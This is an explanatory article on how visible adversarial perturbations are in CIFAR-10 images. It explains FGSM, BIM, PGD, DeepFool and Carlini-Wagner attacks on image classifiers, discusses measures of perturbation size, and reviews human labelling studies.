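# How visible adversarial perturbations are in CIFAR-10 images

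## CIFAR-10 images and three meanings of "looks unchanged"

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make an image classifier mislabel it. The altered image is an adversarial example if a person would still give it the original label. Researchers often call such changes imperceptible, and many test their attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour photographs. Well-known attacks include the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. How visible their changes are depends on the attack, the size of the change, the picture and the observer's task.

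Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 by labelling part of a larger collection of tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 photographs, 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train classifiers on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

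Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number takes up one byte, so it has 256 possible levels, from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1, which makes one level a step of about 0.004.

### Classifiers, losses and attacks

A classifier is a function that takes the 3,072 values and returns one of the ten labels. A neural network computes a probability for each label and picks the label with the highest probability. Its loss is a number that falls as the probability it gives the correct label rises. During training, an algorithm computes how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

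An attacker can apply the same calculation to the image. The parameters now stay fixed, and the algorithm computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It consists of 3,072 slopes, one per value, which the attacker uses to decide whether to make each value brighter or darker.

Computing this gradient directly requires access to the network, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, a 2020 survey, defines this setting broadly, allowing the attacker to know the parameters, the dataset and anything else about the model. Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims at one specific wrong label, such as "truck" for a photograph of a frog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *Towards Robust Deep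 Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) describes an untargeted attack as a targeted one with a set of acceptable targets.

### How the idea began, and its formal definition

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They set out to test an assumption that sounds almost too obvious to state: if a classifier gets a photograph right, it should also get right any image very close to that photograph, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. They took an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest perturbation *r* that would produce that label:

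$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \text{ and } x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *m* is the number of values in the image and ‖*r*‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The exact problem is hard to solve for a neural network, so they used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the length of *r* and the loss for label *l*. They searched for a weight at which the classifier returned *l*. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied.

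None of those images came from CIFAR-10. Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), the much larger photographs of ImageNet, and images from YouTube. They showed example pictures as evidence that the changes were hard to see, but did not test observers. The size of the changes also varied widely between datasets. Across 64 ImageNet examples, the root-mean-square change per value averaged 0.0065, less than two of the 256 levels. On the digits, the average minimum change ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 depending on the model, or about 15 to 36 levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) therefore seems right to limit the claim of indistinguishability to "some datasets, such as ImageNet" when summarising these results.

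The 2013 work also contained an early form of adversarial training. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) describes this method as adding adversarial examples to the training set and retraining, which takes extra computation and loses some accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues kept adding new adversarial examples while training a small digit classifier and brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network that used only weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting. The method was impractical at the time because each new example needed its own computationally intensive optimisation.

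The formal definition that grew out of this work has three conditions. In the notation of Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, an image *x̂* is an adversarial example for an image *x* of class *c* if

$$F(x)=c,\qquad F(\hat{x})\neq c,\qquad D(x,\hat{x})\leq\varepsilon$$

The classifier *F* must label the original image correctly, since otherwise there is no correct label to change, and it must mislabel the altered image. The distance *D* between the two images must not exceed the budget *ε*.

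This definition uses a distance bound in place of an observer, on the assumption that a close enough image will look the same. Borji would drop the bound and require only that the true class stay the same, with human experts judging the class where no physical measurement can settle it. That version allows blur, rotation and plainly visible noise. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) contrasts work that describes perturbations as imperceptible with work that allows a conspicuous patch on the image.

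### Measuring the size of a change

Write *δ* for the perturbation, the altered image minus the original, with entries *δᵢ* for *i* from 1 to 3,072. Researchers mostly measure it with one of three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L0 norm counts changed values, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. For a CIFAR-10 image, as Sharif and colleagues note, they can reach at most 3,072, 55.43 and 1. (Some authors count changed pixels for L0, in which case the maximum is 1,024.)

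Engineers who work on image compression more often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which expresses the mean squared error in decibels. With values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{3072}\sum_i\delta_i^2$$

A higher PSNR means a closer match. For images of this size the formula reduces to 34.87 − 20 log₁₀‖*δ*‖₂, so PSNR carries exactly the same information as the L2 norm and must rank any set of perturbations in the same order. Four simple changes, worked out from these formulas, give a feel for the numbers:

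| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1 level | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 48.1 dB |
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 | 30.1 dB |
| One colour value goes from 0 to 255 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 34.9 dB |
| Random Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | nearly 3,072 | about 2.8 | roughly 0.18 | about 26 dB |

The image with the single changed value has a better PSNR than the one with every value changed by 8 levels. But the single change can turn a black pixel pure red, and a viewer could probably point to it. None of these numbers depends on where in the picture the change falls or what surrounds it. Other measures, such as SSIM and LPIPS, are meant to take that into account.

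### Three claims inside "imperceptible"

When a paper calls a perturbation imperceptible, it may be making any of three claims about people, and each needs its own experiment.

The strictest meaning of "looks unchanged" is that the altered image is *indistinguishable* from the original, meaning that an observer who sees both cannot tell them apart. Sharif and colleagues mention the ABX test as a way to check this. The observer sees images A and B, then a third image X that is a copy of one of them, and has to decide which one it matches. If the observer's answers are no better than chance, the two images are indistinguishable for that observer under those viewing conditions.

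A weaker claim is that the altered image is *inconspicuous*, meaning that an observer who sees it without the original does not suspect tampering. This is closer to what happens outside a laboratory, where a person checking a picture seldom has the original.

Finally, "looks unchanged" may mean only that the observer still gives the image the *same label*. A person can do that while clearly seeing that something is wrong with the image.

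Adding the Gaussian noise from the last row of the table to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a green frog on a smooth leaf would change a typical pixel value by about 13 levels. The coloured speckle on the leaf would be obvious next to the original, so the two images would not be indistinguishable. The noise would not be inconspicuous either, because even without the original the picture would look unusually grainy for a photograph. Nearly anyone would still call it a picture of a frog, so the label would survive.

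There is a little evidence that people can recognize images despite noise of this strength. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, asked one person to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with exactly this noise added, who got 90.10% right. Two strong networks, trained only on clean images, scored 52.06% and 60.90% on the full noisy test set. A percentage from one participant is very weak evidence, and random noise is not an attack, but the result is consistent with the example of the imagined frog.

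A change can also satisfy some of these meanings but not others. A slight warming of all the colours may be easy to spot beside the original but raise no suspicion without it. If someone carefully retouched the antlers out of a photograph of a deer, which might take only a few dozen pixels at this resolution, the picture could look entirely natural but read as a horse. The change would then be inconspicuous but would alter the label. Only indistinguishability implies the other two, because people who cannot tell two images apart will be no more suspicious of one than of the other and should name the same object in both.

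Which meaning of "looks unchanged" matters depends on what the attacker needs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search that found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, because they can more easily deny the attack and continue it for longer, but they can usually make a bigger change or start from a different image instead. Borji adds that nobody looks at the inputs to many automated systems. Where there is a human guard, as with a disguised traveller at an airport, Sharif and colleagues think researchers should measure whether the guard can reliably tell altered cases from unaltered ones. Their own experiments measured labels, which they list as a limitation.

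### How well people label the clean images

People mislabel some unaltered images, so a test of whether they still give the same label after a perturbation needs their accuracy on the originals as a baseline. *Object Recognition Using Deep Neural Networks* (2014) dates an early estimate of human accuracy on CIFAR-10, 94%, to 2011.

In Ho-Phuoc's main experiment, sixty students each labelled 1,000 images from the test set, so six people judged each of its 10,000 images. They could practise on the training images first and had no time limit. Their average accuracy was 93.91%, with a spread of 1.52 points, while the best of the five networks tested scored 96.96%. All six people were right on 7,929 images, exactly one was wrong on another 1,247, and nobody chose the official label for 29.

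Those 29 images look like another class, for instance a cat that could be a dog or a deer that could be a horse, and do not seem especially blurred or noisy. Ho-Phuoc suspects that low resolution makes such confusions more likely, and expects that people would do better with larger pictures. That is plausible, but the students never saw larger versions of the photographs, so the experiment cannot show how many errors come from resolution.

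A much larger set of labels supports the same conclusion. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 judgments of the test images from online workers, about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) report in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* that the workers saw each image enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels. They found that most images were identifiable at that size and that people most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

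It is less clear how much real ambiguity this implies. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) find that the annotators agreed unanimously on only 35.7% of the test images, while eight neural networks did so on 83.5%, and they interpret the human disagreement as a sign of genuine ambiguity. But unanimity among 51 people is a strict standard. If each worker clicked a wrong label at random 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on only about 36% of images, even if every image were clear. Ho-Phuoc's 79% for six unhurried students is probably a better guide to how many images are easy, and the CIFAR-10H labels are more useful for finding which images people disagree on.

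Accuracy also depends on who labels the images and how carefully. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that in CIFAR-10N, a set of crowd labels for the training images, 9.03% of the labels were still wrong after the researchers combined the workers' answers. The error rate in individual batches ranged from 7.14% to 10.80%.

For this reason, a study of altered images needs its own clean comparison group. Sharif and colleagues had one in each of their two CIFAR-10 experiments, where people labelled 100 randomly chosen clean photographs that the classifier had identified correctly. Average accuracy was 93% in one group and 91% in the other, even though none of the images had been perturbed.

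## How FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner compute a change

Each attack leaves its own pattern of changes, and much of the pattern follows from the problem that the attack solves. FGSM and BIM start with a fixed budget and try to raise the classifier's loss as far as possible within it. Carlini-Wagner starts with a chosen wrong label and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. This is the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013, except that the attacker can now choose the norm. With *L* for the loss and *y* for the correct label, the problem for FGSM and BIM is

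$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here too, *x* + *δ* must be a valid image. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, uses the budget form as its general definition of an attack. Researchers still use both kinds of attack. For example, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

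### Three pixels and three smallest changes

A tiny example shows how the choice of norm shapes the result. Suppose a picture has three grey pixels, with one value each, and a classifier computes a score for the correct label. The score rises by 4 for each unit added to the first value, by 2 for the second and by 1 for the third. These slopes are the gradient of the score. If the label changes once the score has fallen by 0.7, the attacker has to lower the three values by amounts that satisfy

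$$4r_1+2r_2+r_3=0.7$$

Many combinations work, and which one is smallest depends on the norm. Under L-infinity only the largest change counts, so an attacker who lowers the first value by 0.1 can also lower the other two by 0.1 without increasing the norm. The score then falls by 0.1 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.7. L2 squares each change, so large changes add disproportionately to the norm, and the smallest solution changes each value in proportion to its slope. Under L0 only the number of changed values counts. Changing any one of the three values is enough, and the first needs the smallest reduction, 0.7 / 4 = 0.175.

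| Norm to minimise | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | even |
| L2 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.033 | graded |
| L0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | isolated |

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the general L-infinity and L2 solutions for a linear classifier. If *g* is the list of slopes and *s* is the required fall in the score, the L-infinity solution moves every value by *s* / ‖*g*‖₁, where ‖*g*‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute slopes. The L2 solution subtracts *s gᵢ* / ‖*g*‖₂² from value *i*. In both solutions, a value goes down if its slope is positive and up if its slope is negative.

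On a photograph, the L-infinity solution would be a faint change of equal strength everywhere. The L2 solution would be strongest where the classifier's score is most sensitive and fade out elsewhere, and the L0 solution would change only a few pixels. A neural network's gradients change as the image changes, so real attacks only approximate these patterns.

### FGSM: one step of equal size everywhere

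Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attack is short enough to write on one line:

$$x'=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))\big)$$

The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each of the image's 3,072 values. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, so the attacker adds *ε* to each value whose slope is positive and subtracts *ε* from each value whose slope is negative. Clipping then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

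Nearly every value moves by exactly *ε*. A pixel's red, green and blue values each go up or down, which gives eight possible colour shifts. The pixel gets lighter if all three values rise and darker if all three fall. The other six combinations shift it towards red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. With a budget of 8 levels, a pale sky pixel with the values 150, 190 and 230 might become 158, 182 and 238, a slight shift towards magenta. The pixel next to it might shift towards green.

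The size of the FGSM step does not depend on what the picture shows, so a patch of flat sky changes by as much as a patch of fur, although noise is usually easier to see on the sky. The pattern of the changes depends on the classifier. A region takes on a uniform tint if the gradient has the same signs throughout it, and looks speckled if the signs vary from pixel to pixel.

The equal step has two exceptions. A value of 250 can rise by only 5 levels before it reaches 255, so very bright and very dark areas may change less. A value whose slope is exactly zero does not change at all, and this can affect almost the whole image. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the slopes of the usual loss, cross-entropy, become so small that a computer rounds them to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse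 Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model for which nearly all the slopes were rounded to zero in this way. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which does not alter its labels, restored the slopes.

The sign function makes the pattern even, but a one-step attack can do without it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant, "Fast Gradient L2", that divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and so keeps the relative sizes of the slopes. On the three pixels, it would give graded changes in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1.

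FGSM uses the budget *ε* that the researcher chooses and does not search for the smallest one that works. On the three pixels, a budget of 0.05 lowers the score by only 0.35 and fails, while a budget of 0.2 succeeds but moves every value twice as far as necessary. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM's inventors designed it for speed, not to produce minimal changes. The visibility of an FGSM perturbation therefore depends heavily on the chosen *ε*.

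### Why many tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that such a crude step works at all. The linear argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* explains it by the number of values in an image. If a model computes a score as a weighted sum *w* · *x*, then adding a perturbation *δ* changes the score by *w* · *δ*. Under an L-infinity budget, the best choice is to move every value by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign. The change in the score is then

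$$w\cdot\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)=\varepsilon\|w\|_1=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

Here *n* is the number of values and *m* is the average absolute weight. The largest change to any one value stays at *ε* regardless of image size, but the effect on the score grows with *n*.

If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1, moving one CIFAR-10 value by one level changes the score by about 0.0004. Moving all 3,072 values by one level, each in the right direction, changes it by about 1.2. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel and the typical change would be only about 0.02, roughly 55 times smaller. The random and coordinated changes have equally large steps at every pixel and differ only in their signs.

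The paper has some evidence that random noise is a poor substitute for FGSM examples in training. Two networks trained on handwritten digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

For logistic regression, a linear model that separates two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM with *ε* = 0.25. It also notes that a person would not readily recognise the perturbation as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. So the change may look meaningless even when the model and its weights are very simple.

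The damage from a perturbation is harder to calculate for neural networks. With ten classes, one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class at once, and in a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that, for both reasons, a calculation based on the L1 norm of the weights can overestimate the damage. For a deep network, *ε* times the L1 norm of the gradient only estimates how much the loss will rise, and the estimate gets less reliable as *ε* grows.

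*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested its main assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the FGSM direction crossed more region boundaries than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

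The linear estimate may still be useful, because a line with many slight bends can be almost straight. Carlini and Wagner moved gradually from an original image to its adversarial version, using the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target label's raw score rose roughly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a parabola whose slope grows steadily from zero has a correlation of about 0.97 with a straight line over the interval from 0 to 1.

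*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) compares small and large perturbation budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as a many-step attack. As the budget grew, the perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image, and some successful ones pointed partly against it. The linear argument therefore seems right about why small coordinated changes matter, but it does not reliably predict the best perturbation when the budget is large.

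The argument also implies that larger images need much smaller changes if the average slope stays the same, because they have more values to add up. An ImageNet picture at 299 by 299 pixels has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. But different networks have different slopes. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the average L-infinity change for a random target was 0.006 on ImageNet, about half the 0.013 on CIFAR-10.

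### BIM and PGD: many small steps

Since the slopes change along the way, an attacker can do better by taking a small step, computing the gradient again and repeating. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM in this form:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{k+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big)$$

The step size is *α*. After every step, the clipping function brings each value back to within *ε* of the original and into the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level and set the number of steps to the smaller of *ε* + 4 and 1.25*ε*, with *ε* in levels. When *ε* is 8, this gives ten steps, two more than a value needs to reach the limit.

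Under this budget, a value whose slope stays positive rises by one level per step, reaches +8 at the eighth step and stays there because of the clipping. A value whose slope is positive for seven steps and negative for three ends at +4, and one whose slope keeps changing sign may end close to where it began. Across the image, the changes are spread over the whole range from −8 to +8. If a value is well inside the valid range and its slope is never exactly zero, the ten steps can produce 11 changes: the even numbers from −8 to +8, plus −7 and +7, which the clipping makes possible. FGSM allows only two. A pixel therefore has 1,331 possible colour shifts under BIM and eight under FGSM.

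For a linear classifier, the gradient signs never change, so BIM with enough steps gives exactly the same image as FGSM. The two patterns therefore differ because of the network's curvature. At the same *ε*, BIM cannot exceed FGSM's maximum change, and its L2 norm is usually smaller because some values stop short of the limit, while FGSM comes close to the largest L2 norm that the limit permits. Basic BIM completes all its steps even if the label changes earlier, so it may also change the image more than necessary.

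Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. They described the iterative perturbations as much finer and found that these did not destroy the image even at higher *ε*, whereas FGSM at large *ε* made pictures unrecognisable. BIM produced better adversarial images than FGSM when *ε* was below 48 levels, after which it stopped improving. The finer pattern is consistent with how BIM works, but Kurakin and colleagues judged it by looking at example pictures. BIM's higher success rate may matter more for visibility than its finer pattern, because an attacker who fools the classifier more often at a given *ε* can use a smaller one.

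PGD runs the same iteration from a different starting point. BIM starts at the original image, while PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget:

$$x_0=x+u,\qquad u_i\ \text{drawn uniformly from}\ [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$$

*Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, implements PGD this way. Terminology varies slightly between papers, and *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats iterative FGSM as PGD without random starts.

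The random start adds noise of its own. As *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) notes, uniform sampling puts only a few values at the limits, and the later steps push many of them outwards. How much of the initial noise survives depends on the settings. To train their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels. A value that starts at −8 and rises at every step ends at +6, short of the +8 limit because of where it started. With the 20 steps they used for their hardest test, it would reach +8.

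The extra steps made the attack stronger. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy dropped to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, all with the same budget. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD many times from random points around the same image. The runs reached similar losses but ended about as far apart as two random points within the budget. Two PGD attacks on one photograph can therefore produce quite different speckle, and a published example shows only one of many possible patterns.

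Croce and Hein found that PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss could make weak defences look strong. They therefore built AutoAttack, which combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. They tested it on more than 50 models, and for almost all of them it gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence, and by 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench was using it to rank more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

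### DeepFool: repeated steps to the nearest boundary

DeepFool repeatedly applies the L2 solution from the three-pixel example. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current image, finds the wrong label with the nearest boundary, and moves the image straight to that boundary. Because the network is not actually linear, the image may keep its old label, so DeepFool computes new slopes and repeats the step until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then enlarge the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary. The result is a graded pattern that is usually close to the smallest possible, but not guaranteed to be the smallest. An L-infinity version of the step changes every value by the same amount, as FGSM does, but sets that amount from the distance to the boundary.

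### Carlini-Wagner: a trade-off between size and success

Carlini and Wagner also look for the smallest change, but use a general optimisation method and always aim at a specific wrong label *t*. (An attacker who would accept any wrong label can run the attack for all nine and keep the smallest result.) The requirement that the classifier return label *t* is awkward for an optimiser, because a label either changes or does not and gives no hint of progress. They therefore replace it with a function *f* that measures how far the image is from success:

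$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

*Z* stands for the logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities. If a frog photograph has a logit of 9 for "frog" and 6 for the target "truck", and all other logits are lower, *f* is 3. It falls as the "truck" logit catches up and reaches 0 when the two are equal. The confidence setting *κ* is the lead that the attack tries to give "truck" over the highest other logit, so a tie is enough when *κ* = 0.

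The attack then minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and *f*:

$$\min_w\ \big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2+c\cdot f\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

The Carlini-Wagner attack writes the altered image as (tanh(*w*) + 1)/2. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, this expression lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can choose any numbers for *w* and still get a valid image. Clipping would also keep the image valid, but it can leave the search stuck when a value has moved well beyond the limit, where small changes have no effect.

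The constant *c* sets how much weight the attack gives to failure relative to the size of the change to the image. In the three-pixel example, *f* is how much of the required 0.7 drop in the score remains. With *c* = 0.05, the best compromise is to lower the values by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. This lowers the score by only 0.525, so the attack fails. At *c* = 0.067 it just succeeds, with the changes 0.133, 0.067 and 0.033 from the table. A larger *c* has the same ideal solution in this linear case, but with a real network it can make the optimiser move too quickly towards the target label and settle on a larger change than necessary.

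Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest *c* for which the attack succeeds. When comparing versions of *f*, they tried 20 values of *c* by binary search and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each. They also start from several random points near the original image, because a single run can get stuck at a poor solution.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for *f* on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the best produced changes about a third as large as the worst. Probabilities change less steadily than logits, so losses based on them can do badly. The slopes of these losses are tiny near the original image and much steeper near the boundary. In one measurement, the average slope grew from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹, a factor of about half a million, so no single *c* can balance the two parts of the objective at both ends of that range.

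### The pattern that the L2 attack leaves

Once the target label leads by *κ*, *f* stops falling and only the size of the change matters. The optimiser then moves the image back towards the original until the lead is about to drop below *κ*. At that point the perturbation is proportional to the gradient of *f* at the altered image, except where pixel values are at 0 or 1 or labels tie. The perturbation therefore keeps the relative sizes of the slopes, whereas FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient at the original image.

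The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack concentrates its changes on the pixels that most affect the classifier's scores. Its objective doesn't account for texture or human vision. In a photograph of a frog on a smooth leaf, the attack will change the leaf if the scores are sensitive to it, even though a person might see the change more easily there than on the frog.

Saving the image also alters the perturbation, because the optimiser works with continuous numbers but a stored image has only 256 levels per value. Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest level, so any change of less than half a level disappears, including the faint outer parts of the graded pattern. Rounding can also undo the attack, because the altered image lies so close to the boundary. When that happens, they adjust one value at a time until the classifier assigns the target label again. They say that earlier work had largely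 ignored this problem, which rarely matters for an FGSM step of 0.1.

The setting *κ* affects visibility because a larger lead generally takes a larger change. Attackers may want a larger lead so that the image also fools other networks. In a test on MNIST with two models trained on separate halves of the data, the share of examples that fooled the second model rose with *κ* and was close to 100% when *κ* was about 20. Two Carlini-Wagner images may differ a good deal in how much they were changed, so a study of their visibility needs to report *κ*.

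### The L-infinity and L0 versions

For L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner replace the L2 term with one that penalises each change by the amount it exceeds a threshold *τ*. Penalising only the largest change works badly because, if two values have nearly equal changes, the optimiser reduces the larger one, lets the other grow past it, and then alternates between them. The threshold starts at 1. Each time all the changes fit below it, the attack lowers *τ* by 10% and runs the optimiser again from the last solution. The search ends when the changes no longer fit.

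On the three pixels, this pushes all the changes towards 0.1. On a photograph, the pattern should be close to even but less uniform than FGSM's, because the attack penalizes only changes above the threshold and so doesn't push every value to the limit. Lowering the threshold in 10% steps also leaves it slightly higher than necessary at the end.

The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack first runs the L2 attack with all pixels free to change. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's gradient by its change, resets the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, and keeps it there. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails.

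In the three-pixel example, the first-round contributions to the fall in the score are 0.533, 0.133 and 0.033, so the procedure removes the third pixel. The L2 attack then lowers the remaining two pixels by 0.14 and 0.07. Their contributions are 0.56 and 0.14, so the procedure removes the second pixel. The first pixel must now produce the whole fall in the score, which requires lowering it by 0.175. On larger problems, the procedure may miss the best set of pixels because it never restores a pixel it has removed.

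Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as one change even if all three of its colours move. Only the valid range limits how far those colours can move, so the few pixels the attack still changes may change strongly. The range can also force the attack to change more pixels. If the first of the three pixels had a value of only 0.1, it could fall by no more than 0.1 and would lower the score by 0.4. The second pixel would have to fall by 0.15 to lower the score by the other 0.3, so the attack would alter two pixels instead of one.

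## What the perturbations measure and look like on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner made the most complete comparison of these attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2016. They attacked a small convolutional network that labelled 80% of the test images correctly, when the best networks reached 95%. They used the first 1,000 test images and chose the target label in three ways: at random, as the easiest wrong label to reach, or as the hardest. The table gives the mean size of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

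| Attack | Measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| BIM | L-infinity | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | pixels changed | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |

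For a random target, the largest change to any pixel value that BIM and the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack needed was between 3 and 4 levels out of 256. The L0 attack changed about 13 of the 1,024 pixels.

Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM and BIM at many budgets on each image, rather than one fixed budget, and kept the smallest that worked, so the perturbations look fainter than they do in most published pictures of these attacks. The FGSM averages also exclude failed attacks. With a random target, FGSM succeeded on only about half the images, presumably the easier half, and the mean of 0.34 for the hardest target is based on about ten images.

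The easiest-target column is too low for a different reason. The network already mislabelled about 20% of the images, and these count as successes with a change of zero. If they make up exactly a fifth of the images, the mean L2 change for the rest is about 0.21 instead of 0.17.

Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks did for every norm, but in their table BIM's value for the easiest target is 0.0078, smaller than their 0.0092. Their attack lowers its threshold in 10% steps, which may account for part of the gap.

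### Putting the sizes on one scale

An L-infinity change of 0.013 and an L2 change of 0.33 are hard to compare directly. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with an L-infinity budget of *ε* has an L2 norm of at most 55.43*ε*. Multiplying any L2 norm by 4.6 gives the root-mean-square change per value, in brightness levels, and PSNR follows from the earlier formula.

| Change | L2 | Root-mean-square change, in levels | PSNR |
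|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, easiest target | 0.17 | 0.8 | 50.3 dB |
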